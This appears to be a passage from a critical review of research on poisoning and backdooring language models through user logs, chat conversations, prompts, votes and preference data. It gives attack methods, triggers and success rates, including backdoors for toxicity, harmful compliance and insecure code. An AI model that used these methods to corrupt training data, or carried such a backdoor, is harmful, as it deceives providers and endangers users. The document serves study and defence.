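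In the version of the attack that uses wrong labels, the attacker submits hostile reviews of James Bond marked as positive, and the model learns to classify text containing the name as positive even when it is hostile. With 100 such examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the negative test texts that mentioned James Bond, while its accuracy on ordinary test examples didn't drop.

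Examples with correct labels can also do harm, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose an attacker submits a lukewarm film review that mentions James Bond three times. A fair reader would call the review slightly positive, so its positive label is correct. If the model predicts a negative label, training strengthens the link between all the words in the review and the positive label, because the review has few cheerful words to account for that label. The other words vary from one poisoned review to the next, but "James Bond" appears in all of them, so its link to the positive label grows the most. Eventually, the name can make the model label even an openly abusive text as positive.

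One hundred correctly labelled examples produced a misclassification rate of 55.6%, and 400 raised it to 77.6%. Fewer than 100 had little effect. This agrees with the NIST taxonomy's general observation that attacks with correct labels need more examples. But a person checking each label would find nothing to correct, and Wan and colleagues point out that the attack would still work if the provider threw away the submitted labels and supplied its own.

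Choosing examples by score mainly helped the effect spread to tasks that differed from the poisoned ones. Randomly chosen texts with wrong labels worked better than the scored ones on sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but much worse on toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%). The trigger didn't need to be a neutral name. The phrase "this talentless actor" also worked, even though the model had presumably seen many texts that used those words as an insult.

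### Making the model fail at everything

The second experiment by Wan and colleagues used the full collection, with 756 tasks for training and 119 kept back for testing. The attacker put the trigger in the input of each poisoned example and also made it the correct output, so a question mentioning James Bond had the answer "James Bond". The attacker poisoned 2 to 72 tasks, with 5 to 20 examples in each.

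The resulting models often failed in a way they had not been trained to. Instead of repeating the name, they tended to return a single letter or stop immediately. When the trigger was present, their outputs averaged 2 characters, compared with 28 for the correct outputs. Scores on held-out tasks fell by 39.3 points on average, but without the trigger the poisoned model did about as well as a clean one.

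Spreading the examples over many tasks turned out to be critical. Wan and colleagues held the total at 756 poisoned examples and changed only the number of tasks:

| Poisoned tasks | Drop in score when the trigger appears |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 10.6 points |
| 18 | 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the run |
| 36 | 42.9 to 46.0 points |

The clean model also loses some points because inserting a name can make the reference answer wrong. With two poisoned tasks, the model seems to learn an oddity of those tasks, but with 36, the simplest pattern that fits the data is that the name changes the answer in any task. Someone poisoning a provider's logs would therefore do better to mention the trigger in translations, summaries and coding questions than to repeat one request. Varied requests also look more like ordinary use.

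Larger models were easier to poison in the classification experiment, but in this one the 11-billion-parameter model was more resistant than the smallest, losing 25.0 points compared with 36.9. So the paper's claim that larger models are more vulnerable holds for only one of its two attacks.

Some features of the set-up favoured the attacker. In the classification experiment, the model trained on the data ten times, and the poison took effect late, with a misclassification rate of 21.4% after two passes. A provider that trains on its logs only once may see a weaker effect. Wan and colleagues also stopped after instruction tuning, so they didn't test the objection from He and colleagues that preference tuning might undo the damage. Wan and colleagues concede that OpenAI trained InstructGPT on only a small fraction of the queries it received, which made it unlikely that any particular attacker's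 text would enter the training data.

### When the user's reply is what the model imitates

Weeks and colleagues gave the attacker much less control over the dataset. They studied chatbots that a provider regularly fine-tunes on recent conversations. The attacker could only talk to the bot from one or more accounts, alongside honest users.

These chatbots learn from the human side of the conversation. The input is the last three turns, and the target is the user's next message, $u$. Ordinary imitation would instead use the logged response, $y^{\log}$, as the target. Designers of such systems prefer to train on users' messages because a bot that trains on its own replies will reinforce its mistakes. But an attacker then doesn't have to trick the bot into saying anything, because the model is trained to imitate the attacker's own messages.

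Weeks and colleagues attacked two models that were small even for 2023. One, which they call DD-BART, was a 140-million-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on everyday English dialogues. The other was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook had trained on conversations chosen to show qualities such as empathy. Other chatbots played the honest users. For each model, the team generated 24,000 conversations of ten turns, which gave 120,000 training pairs. In each of five trials, they trained the model on a random half of these pairs.

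The malicious users were also programs. The simplest picked abusive tweets from an existing dataset, ignoring the conversation. Another was a chatbot the team trained on toxic Reddit exchanges, and its insults fitted what the victim had just said. A third was an off-the-shelf language model the team prompted to be rude, which took much less work. Insults that fitted the conversation generally did more damage, presumably because a model can learn a reply more easily when it follows from the context.

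The following figures are the percentages of test messages to which the victim, the chatbot trained on Reddit, gave a toxic reply after one round of training.

| Conversations containing injected abuse | DD-BART, polite message | DD-BART, toxic message | BlenderBot, polite message | BlenderBot, toxic message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 9.58 | 0.20 | 4.64 |
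| 10% | 3.42 | 37.80 | 2.66 | 24.38 |
| 30% | 21.98 | 60.52 | 7.60 | 40.06 |

When attackers took part in 1% of conversations, a polite user would hardly notice the attack, though the bots were much more likely to answer abuse with abuse. The attackers had to take part in 30% of all conversations to make DD-BART insult polite people about a fifth of the time. That would be very hard on a popular service but quite feasible on one with few users. BlenderBot resisted the attack better, which Weeks and colleagues attribute to its carefully chosen training conversations.

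They also planted a backdoor. The malicious agent sent a harmless message containing an ordinary word as the trigger, let the bot answer, and then replied with abuse. The training input covered the last three turns, so the abusive reply became the target for an input that contained the trigger. When the agent did this in 10% of conversations, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 74.8% of polite messages with the trigger and only 1.3% of those without it. About two of the user's five turns in each affected conversation were abusive, so abuse made up roughly 4% of the training pairs. The attack failed almost completely when the agent did this in 1% of conversations.

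The backdoor worked against BlenderBot only when the abuse was repetitive. The rate never exceeded about 8% with varied insults, but when an agent kept using similar phrases, the rate reached 70.6% at a 10% injection rate and 99.5% at 30%. Repetition makes an association easier to learn, but it also makes the attack easier to find by looking for duplicates.

Weeks and colleagues note that using simulated conversations may have affected the results in ways they couldn't measure. They also didn't model accounts, so their percentages don't show how many people an attacker would need. Their classifier missed about a third of toxic text, so the true rates were probably higher than those in the table. Filters for toxic language removed much of the effect unless the attacker reworded the insults to get past them. A user who plants a false fact might not need to reword anything, because a polite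 sentence that gives the arguments of `copy_table` in the wrong order contains no toxic language.

### Attacking through the prompt alone

In both earlier experiments, the attacker influences the text the model learns to produce or the labels attached to it, or at least chooses texts whose labels are known in advance. A provider seems much safer if it keeps only the prompts, generates new responses and scores them with a reward model. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning worked this way. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) set out to attack this method in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*.

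Their attacker is an ordinary customer who knows neither the reward model nor the language model. The labellers are honest, and the reward model is intact. The attacker wants the language model to become toxic when a prompt mentions a certain political figure and to remain polite otherwise.

The weak point is that a reward model makes mistakes. Some toxic responses get high scores because the reward model doesn't recognise them as toxic. These mistakes do little harm if they are rare and unrelated to one another, since training also sees many correct scores. An attacker can make them common for one subject by sending prompts that tend to produce exactly those responses. The steps are as follows:

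1. The attacker finds prompts to which a language model responds with text that is toxic but highly rated, using a small public model and a public classifier as stand-ins for the provider's.
2. The attacker adds the trigger and sends the prompts to the service, which stores them for training.
3. During reinforcement learning, the provider's model answers the prompts, and some of the answers are toxic.
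4. The reward model gives these answers high scores, so training makes similar answers more likely when the trigger is present.

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of finding the prompts. One was to search existing sentences for ones that had the desired effect only when the trigger was present. The other exploited language models' tendency to repeat text. The prompt included a toxic sentence that the classifier had rated highly and a prefix that an algorithm had adjusted to make repetition more likely. This gives the attacker considerable influence over the response while supplying only a prompt, much as users did with Tay's repeat function.

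The attacked models were the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and three smaller open models built to imitate GPT-3. All were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning method used for InstructGPT, which limits how much each update can change the model. The training set for the main test had 4,000 prompts, so poisoning 1% of them meant altering about 40. Chen and colleagues estimate that between two and ten users could reach that share on a service like InstructGPT. This is plausible, since two customers who used their full quotas could have supplied more than 1% of InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning prompts.

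To measure the effect, they had the models continue 700 toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, with and without the trigger, and scored the responses with a separate toxicity classifier. For Llama 2 at a 1% share, searching for existing sentences raised toxicity by 26.5% when the trigger appeared. The optimised prompts raised it by 226.9%, from 0.078 to 0.254. The score therefore more than tripled, although the abstract describes it as "up to two times higher". Before the attack, adding the trigger had lowered toxicity slightly.

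The gap between 26.5% and 226.9% shows how much the effect depends on the prompts. The optimised prompts had their largest effect at the 1% share, and the effect at other shares was as low as 36.2%. If the attack worked as steadily as the four steps suggest, a larger share of poison should not have had a smaller effect. The outcome may vary a lot between training runs, so it would be unwise to treat 226.9% as typical.

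The reward models are a more serious limitation. Chen and colleagues used small public classifiers that detect hate speech, toxic comments or negative sentiment, and rewarded responses for being inoffensive. OpenAI trained its reward model on people's rankings of whole answers, and a response that only repeats part of the prompt would probably score badly with it. The attack should work wherever the attacker can find responses that the reward model overrates, but these may be much harder to find without access to a good reward model. Chen and colleagues conclude that a covert compromise is "potentially inevitable" whichever reward model or language model a provider uses, but they tested only three classifiers and a few small models, which can't support such a broad claim.

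### What the attacker must control

The three experiments correspond to different uses of a log record, and one of them covers two.

| Experiment | What the attacker supplies | What stays out of the attacker's control | Closest use of a log record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, wrong labels | The input and the output | The rest of the data | Imitating the exchange |
| Wan and colleagues, correct labels | The input | The label, if the provider writes it | The prompt, with an answer from someone else |
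| Weeks and colleagues | One side of a conversation | The bot's replies and other users' messages | Imitation, with the user's message as the target |
| Chen and colleagues | The prompt | The response and the reward model | The prompt, with an answer from the model and a score |

Poisoned examples with wrong labels are the most effective, but they are also the hardest to get into a log, because the user must steer the model into a bad response and the provider's filter must then let it through. Wan and colleagues started with poisoned examples already in the dataset, so they didn't test whether a user could get them there. Weeks and colleagues did test this, but for a method that puts the user's words directly into the training target.

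Keeping only the prompts lowers the risk without removing it, and limits what an attacker can achieve. Correctly labelled texts about James Bond can change what a model associates with the name, but an attacker can't teach the wrong order of arguments for `copy_table` with questions that are answered correctly. A prompt in the style of Chen and colleagues could get the model to write the call with its arguments reversed, but training would reinforce that answer only if the reward model scored it above the alternatives. A reward model with no information about the library might score both orders about the same, in which case the attack would have little effect.

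None of the three experiments covers votes or rewards that a provider computes from users' behaviour. They also do not cover methods that learn from the user's follow-up message, such as that of Kleine Buening and colleagues. These methods may offer a more direct way to plant a false fact than any of the attacks in the table.

### What later work has confirmed

The experiments are now old for this field, and all of the models were small compared with those that providers serve today. Their main finding has held up, as researchers have since planted backdoors in newer models and with other kinds of behaviour. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (January 2026) is about a defence, but it first had to produce backdoored models to defend. It combines four kinds of trigger with two planted behaviours, rude answers and refusals to answer. One trigger is a writing style instead of a word, so a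 search for suspicious phrases wouldn't find it. However, poisoned examples made up 20% of the training data, far more than a few users of a large service could supply.

Later evidence on model size is less alarming than the trend in Wan and colleagues' classification experiment, but it isn't reassuring either. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested 21 models with poisoned preference data and found that having more parameters doesn't in itself make a model more resistant. It also found that the planted behaviour could extend to triggers absent from the poisoned data, which resembles the spread to new tasks in Tk-Instruct.

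The vulnerability seems to depend more on the training method than Chen and colleagues allowed when they described it as general. Pathmanathan et al. (2024), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, report that backdoors needed at least 4% poisoned data with PPO-based methods, but as little as 0.5% with direct preference optimisation. Their attacks changed preference labels, while those of Chen and colleagues changed only prompts, so the 4% figure doesn't contradict the result at 1%. But it suggests that PPO, which has a separate reward model between the data and the language model, is a relatively difficult target. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an early attack on reward models needed a possibly impractical amount of poisoned data, and calls for research into how this kind of training stays robust.

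In all of these later studies, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* instead tests what an ordinary user can do by writing prompts and voting on responses.

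## The case that ratings alone can corrupt a model

A user who can only vote on responses can upvote a falsehood only if the model writes it first. Hillel and colleagues found a way to get the model to write one. The user writes a prompt that contains a true statement and a false one, tells the model to pick one at random, and upvotes the response whenever the model picks the false one. The log then records only that a user liked a response the model wrote.

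Training on such records changed which of two answers a small model preferred, often by a lot. It had much less effect on what the model wrote when asked a question, except when the question called for code.

### Getting the model to write the falsehood

Hillel and colleagues reasoned that a good attack prompt should resemble the question that other people will ask later, and should make the false response fairly common but not certain. The attacker therefore asks the model to make a random choice, and ends the prompt with a normal question, such as "What is a wag?" The researchers invented the wag, an animal from the African jungle, for this purpose. The upvoted record then contains both the question and the false answer, and the attacker hopes that the model will give the same answer when someone asks the question on its own.

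Hillel and colleagues report that when given such instructions, GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 46.67% of the time and Zephyr-7B-beta 68% of the time. They attacked Zephyr, an open model, in most of their experiments and used GPT-5 only in this test. At these rates, a user who wanted 200 false responses to upvote would have to send about 300 prompts to Zephyr or 470 to GPT-5, which would take an afternoon by hand and very little work with a script.

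### Why even odds help the attacker

The main experiments used KTO, the preference-tuning method that needs only a thumbs up or down for each response. Hillel and colleagues write its loss as

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[r_\theta(x,y) - z_0(x)]\big)\Big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

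- $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $f$ is the vote, which is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the response under the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before the training.
- $r_\theta$ compares the two. It is zero when training begins and becomes positive if training makes the response more likely.
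- $z_0$ is the average of $r_\theta$ over the responses that the model would now give to the prompt, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall.
- $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off as $r_\theta$ moves away from $z_0$. It was 0.1 in these experiments.
- $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the training records.

The loss on an upvoted response therefore falls when the model raises that response's probability by a larger factor than it does for its responses in general. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, explains that $z_0$ forces the model to learn what makes a response good. If the model raises the probability of a good response in some crude way, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain.

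To see how much a single upvote does, suppose that the model is about to choose between the true and the false statement. It gives each option a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let $s$ be the logit of the false statement and $p$ its probability. A small increase in $s$ raises $\log p$ by $1-p$ times as much. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) derives the same factor for ordinary fine-tuning. KTO treats $z_0$ as fixed during an update, so one upvote pushes $s$ upwards by an amount proportional to

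$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \beta\,\sigma'\big(\beta[r_\theta - z_0]\big)\,(1-p).$$

When training begins, $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero and $\sigma'(0)$ is one quarter. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push is $0.025(1-p)$.

If the user had told the model to repeat the false statement, $p$ might be 99% and the push would be 0.00025, compared with 0.0125 at 50%, which is fifty times as large. A response with a probability of 1% would get a push of almost 0.025, but the user would have to send about 100 prompts to see it once. The average push per prompt is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 50%.

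The prompts in Hillel and colleagues' attack get their advantage from the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the response. The paper partly attributes the attack's strength to $r_\theta$ starting near zero for these prompts, but $r_\theta$ starts at zero for every response, including one with a probability of 99%. Only an experiment can show whether a vote on a random-choice prompt will change the answer to a plain question.

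### What the votes changed

In the experiment on imaginary entities, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses. After training, Hillel and colleagues asked the model which of two statements about the entity was correct: the attacker's or one that a healthy model would give. They compared three versions of the attack.

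With random-choice prompts alone, the poisoned model preferred the false statement on 51% of the questions. When the attacker also added the ordinary question to each prompt, the figure rose to 65%. It reached 97% when the attacker could write the training data directly and pair each question with a false answer and an upvote.

The paper gives the unpoisoned model's figure as 0.05% in one place and 5% in another. The smaller one may be a slip, because 5% written as a fraction is 0.05. Either way, the model began with a firm preference for the ordinary answer and lost it. But guessing between two options would give 50%, so the 51% shows only that the model no longer favoured the ordinary answer, not that it had adopted the false one. The 65% is better evidence of a moderate preference for the falsehood.

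Invented financial news had a larger effect. The four false stories included a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 share index. With 1,000 poisoned and 2,000 ordinary examples, the model's preference for the false news rose from 26.75% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary examples, it rose from 32% to 73%. In the 2026 version of the paper, the 73% result comes from one poisoned example for every 100 ordinary ones, which conflicts with the 2025 version, so it is unclear how little poisoned data was enough.

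The third target was code that contacts a web service without checking the server's certificate. Without that check, a program can send passwords to an impostor. The attack succeeded 53% of the time when 40% of the training examples were poisoned.

General ability hardly changed in any of these experiments. On TinyMMLU, a short test covering many academic subjects, the model scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the attack with direct access to the data, so such a test would not have revealed the attack.

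### Choosing a false answer and writing one

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements, so the version of the paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds tests in which the model answers freely. Another language model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the planted claims, and the researchers checked samples of its judgements by hand. Vague signs of influence, such as a negative tone, did not count as success on their own.

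| What the attacker planted | False option preferred in multiple choice | Free answers judged poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary entities, attacker writes the data | 97% | 93% |
| Imaginary entities, attacker only prompts and votes | 65% | 11% |
| Financial news, attacker only prompts and votes | 86.7% | 8% |
| Insecure code, attacker only prompts and votes | 53% | 60% |

The conditions differ somewhat even within a row. For entities and news, the free answers came from models trained on large amounts of data, which should have favoured the attacker. Even with 10,000 training examples, half of them poisoned, only 16% of free answers on facts were false.

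One likely reason for the gap is that the multiple-choice test resembles the attack, since both have the model choose between a true and a false statement. The model may have learned to choose the false statement when given both, without learning to produce it when given neither. The first row of the table supports this explanation, because the falsehood did appear in free answers when the attacker's data paired the plain question with the false answer.

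The tests may also have reused some sentences from training. Hillel and colleagues write that they kept training and test material separate, but in their published configuration the false options come from a file that also supplied training examples. Some questions may therefore have tested whether the model recognised a sentence it had been trained on.

Another reason is that a multiple-choice score compares only the two answers offered. Suppose the false sentence has a probability of 2% and the true one 1%. The test counts the model as choosing the false sentence, even though the model would write it only about once in fifty answers.

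*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap in an independent experiment that used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs to teach models to criticise AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to give the critical responses in the training pairs higher probability than the alternatives, but this preference carried over only partially to what they wrote for new prompts.

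Insecure code is the exception and the most worrying result in the paper. The training prompt already looks like a normal request for code, and the attacker only has to change one setting, whereas inventing a biography for a wag requires much more new text. The model can also already write the insecure version, because turning off the certificate check is a common shortcut in public code.

The reversed `copy_table` call is more like the insecure code than the imaginary animal. Someone who asks for the call will get one of two argument orders, and a small change in preference could decide which. But Hillel and colleagues tested only one widely known weakness, so their result may not extend to an error that the model has rarely or never seen.

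### The result for DPO

The 2026 version also tries the attack with DPO, which needs pairs of responses. The model picked the false answer on 11% of the multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of free answers. In the text, Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to those with KTO, and in the abstract they conclude that the vulnerability is not specific to one loss. This is a generous reading, because the multiple-choice figure is far below the 65% for KTO and not much above their stated baseline of 5%.

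Pathmanathan et al. planted backdoors through DPO by altering the preference data directly, whereas the attacker here can influence that data only through prompts and votes.

Even odds also matter less under DPO. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the same factor, $1-p$, for the preferred response in a pair. The rejected response contributes as well, though. At the word where the two responses part, making the rejected one less likely adds $p$ to the push on the preferred one, and

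$$(1-p) + p = 1.$$

An attacker therefore gets no larger update from a response the model gives 50% of the time than from one it gives 99% of the time, though even odds still make it easier to obtain both responses for the pair. This calculation doesn't explain why the attack did worse with DPO, since an update of constant size should, if anything, help the attack. There were too few experiments to determine the cause.

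### How the experiments favoured the attacker

The 2025 version tested two factual prompts, four headlines and one kind of insecure code, all on one model. The 2026 version added checks on Qwen 2.5-7B, which is about the same size as the first model. Neither version shows how the much larger models that providers now serve would respond to the same votes.

Hillel and colleagues mainly used poisoning shares of 10%, 30% and 40%, which they chose to represent a user whose poisoned feedback is mixed with plenty of honest feedback. These shares are very high for one person. A user who cast a tenth of all the votes on a popular service would be hard to overlook. An attacker might reach that share on a small service, or if the provider trained separately on feedback about one subject.

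The training settings may also have helped the attack. Hillel and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, with a learning rate of 0.0001. The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 0.000005 for KTO and found that this value worked best with LoRA as well. The attack used a rate 20 times as high, so a provider that used a lower rate might see a weaker effect.

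The logs were also simulated. The paper describes every response as coming from the model, but according to its appendix, a program combined prompts with statements generated beforehand and assigned the votes automatically. The separate test of how often models produce the false statement suggests that a real user could have gathered similar records, but it doesn't show that a provider would have selected them for training.

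The experiments also did not include any provider's filters. A prompt that asks for a random choice between two given sentences is unusual, and a provider could search for it. But the researchers tried several wordings and found that a mixture worked at least as well as a single one, so blocking one phrase would not be enough. They acknowledge that commercial providers may already have filters that stop the attack, and report that they contacted major providers about it.

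### When hired annotators cast the false votes

In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, the user supplies the falsehood in the prompt. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who can't do this. These attackers are hired annotators who rank pairs of existing responses and deliberately reverse some of the rankings. The provider then uses the rankings in training through a reward model and PPO, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

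The goal was to make the model's answers longer, which costs money because many services charge by the token. Wang and colleagues reversed 5% of the rankings in a public dataset about harmful and harmless responses. They chose them in three steps:

1. They took the pairs in which the preferred response was shorter than the rejected one.
2. They kept those to which an honestly trained reward model gave nearly equal scores, so that reversing them would do little damage to the model's safety.
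3. From these, they selected the pairs with the largest difference in length.

The poisoned 7-billion-parameter model gave a longer answer than a clean one on 73.10% of test prompts. That share was 57.09% when the researchers skipped the last two steps and chose at random among the pairs from the first step. The full method raised the average answer length from about 63 tokens to 86. The researchers also planted a backdoor by reversing rankings only for questions that began with "How". The model then gave longer answers than the clean one to 70.15% of such questions and 54.37% of other prompts.

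These results show that false votes can affect a language model even when they are used to train a reward model first, which the experiments with KTO and DPO don't test. But the annotators changed only a stylistic trait, the length of responses. Almost every pair of responses differs in length, so they could reward the same trait in thousands of rankings. They could promote a false claim about `copy_table` only if one of the responses already contained it.

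Their method also required the whole dataset, about 330,000 examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case and that later research should give the attacker access to only a small part. An ordinary user who writes prompts doesn't need to see the dataset. For planting one particular falsehood, controlling the prompt may be more useful than working as an annotator.

### Which reasons for confidence survive

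Hillel and colleagues try to refute three reasons for thinking user feedback is safe. Their evidence is strongest against the idea that users are harmless because they can only rate what the model writes. A user who can put a sentence in the prompt can usually get the model to write it, and GPT-5 did so nearly half the time. People who vote on responses to other people's prompts can still only rate what the model writes.

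Preference tuning can change what a model states as fact, not only its style. With direct access to the training data, the researchers taught the model invented facts that it repeated in 93% of free-form answers. When the attacker had only prompts and votes, at least 84% of free-form answers on facts stayed clean, so an ordinary user will find this hard to exploit. The risk is greater for code, where prompts and votes alone made the model write something dangerous in most of its answers.

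The experiments provide the least evidence on whether many honest users' ratings would outweigh one attacker's. KTO offers some protection of this kind. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two responses to the same prompt, and upvotes and downvotes count equally, the update favours the response that the majority prefers. But honest users are unlikely to send the attacker's peculiar prompts, so the attacker may be the only person rating the responses to them. The attacker was probably the only rater of such responses in the experiments too, since a general collection such as UltraFeedback is unlikely to mention wags.

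KTO also gives little weight to an example once $r_\theta$ is very far from $z_0$, which Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest can keep a model from learning mislabelled data. This weighting can't screen out false votes at the start of training, because $r_\theta$ is then zero for every example.

Hillel and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary feedback doesn't remove the effect, and can even help the planted behaviour spread to new questions. Their results on financial news give this only limited support. The false answer won less often with 10,000 ordinary examples than with 2,000, and conflicting accounts of what share of the data was poisoned make it hard to tell how much the ordinary feedback contributed to the drop.

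## How many poisoned examples are enough

Supporters and critics of training on logs disagree first about whether honest data dilutes poisoned data. If it does, an attack's success depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, so an attacker must send more poisoned examples as the provider collects more data. Otherwise, success depends on the number of poisoned examples, and the same few hundred could work against a small dataset or a huge one.

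If an attack must poison 1% of the data, it needs 10,000 examples in a dataset of one million log records and a million examples in a dataset of 100 million. If 250 examples are enough for a dataset of any size, they make up 0.025% of the smaller dataset and 0.00025% of the larger one. Sending a million examples would take a large organised campaign, but two InstructGPT customers could have sent 250 within their quotas.

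### A constant number in initial training

The main evidence for a constant number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for efficient training, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount for their size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

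A poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The team detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is about 200 if the tokens in a passage typically have a probability of 1 in 200. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly deteriorated.

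With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were too few for the attack to work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked on both models despite this difference, which suggests that the poisoned share of the training data did not determine whether it succeeded.

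Souly and colleagues then continued training a half-trained open model, this time using poisoned examples to teach it a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of them were about equally compromised. But the attack needed more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples that training processes before each update to the weights. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, so examples that share an update each contribute less.

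### The same question in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to training on logs, because the model already works as an assistant and the data consists of prompts and responses. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger of three made-up Latin words. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and this hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The curve they fitted to the results was

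$$A = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\,b}},$$

where $A$ is the attack's success rate, $n$ is the size of the dataset and $b$ is the number of poisoned examples. To keep $A$ constant as $n$ grows, the attacker must keep $0.86^{\,b}\ln n$ constant. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies $\ln n$ by 5/3, so the extra poison required is

$$\frac{\ln(5/3)}{-\ln 0.86} \approx 3.4.$$

With a hundred times as much data, the attacker therefore needs three or four more examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit the same results, so extending the curve to 100 million records would be risky.

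They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German after the trigger. The success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That number of poisoned examples is close to the 100 Wan and colleagues used to make a model misjudge texts about James Bond.

The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only while the rest of the training stays the same. When the team lowered GPT-3.5's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 comes from one attack on initial training, so a provider shouldn't treat it as a general safety threshold.

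### Experiments that report a share

*PoisonBench*, by Fu, Sharma and colleagues, seems to support the other view. They wanted models to mention a brand or a politically charged word whenever a trigger appeared. They had a language model work the word into the preferred responses of a public preference dataset, added the trigger to the prompts, and trained on the result with DPO. They varied the poisoning share from 0.01% to 5%. For "Tesla" in Llama-3-8B, they fitted

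$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $f$ is how often the model mentions Tesla and $r$ is the poisoning share, written as a fraction. If the logarithm is natural, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The relationship can't hold over the whole range, though. For "Trump" in the same model, the fitted line predicts a frequency above 100% once the share passes about 2.7%.

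The dataset stayed the same size, which is the main difficulty in applying this result to the dispute about dilution. Doubling the share of poisoned pairs also doubled their number, so the same curve would have appeared if only the number mattered.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, also kept the amount of data fixed. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean fine-tuning and DPO. Three of the four planted behaviors survived: writing gibberish or revealing the prompt after a trigger, and preferring chosen falsehoods without one. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, failed because the models never learned to produce coherent harmful answers, even before the fine-tuning and DPO.

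Zhang and colleagues tested lower shares only for the gibberish attack, the only one that looked promising with so little poison. It clearly survived at shares of 0.001% (a million tokens) and above; the next share down, 0.0001%, is 100,000 tokens. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 250 documents that worked came to about 420,000 tokens, and 100 documents of the same average length would come to 168,000. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on how much poison this attack needs, although one reports it as a share of the training data and the other as a number of documents.

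### Which honest examples count

Neither the total share nor the total number takes account of what the honest data is about. Suppose that $b$ poisoned records contain the reversed `copy_table` call and $h$ honest ones contain the correct call. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives the reversed call, imitation minimises

$$-b\log p - h\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when

$$p = \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

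Records about other subjects don't appear in the formula. If one honest record in 100,000 shows the function, a million records contain 10 correct examples, and 250 poisoned ones would bring $p$ to 96%. A hundred million records contain 1,000 correct examples, and the same 250 poisoned ones would bring $p$ to only 20%. Honest data dilutes the poison in this case because the number of correct examples grows with the dataset.

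Now suppose the attacker reverses the call only when the prompt mentions an invented project name. No honest record contains the name, so $h$ is zero however much data the provider collects, and the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. A real model shares its weights among all subjects and won't match these probabilities exactly, but the calculation explains how a constant number of poisoned examples can be enough for a rare trigger, while a false claim about a familiar subject requires a certain share of the records on that subject.

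The fine-tuning experiments with Llama fit this explanation. The clean data contained harmless instructions and harmful requests paired with refusals, but no examples that paired the trigger with a correct response. A hundred thousand clean examples could therefore leave the backdoor intact.

Fu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because they tried eight triggers with the same 3% share. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model mentioned Tesla when the trigger was present than a clean model did.

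| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| "......" | 20.6 | 1.9 |
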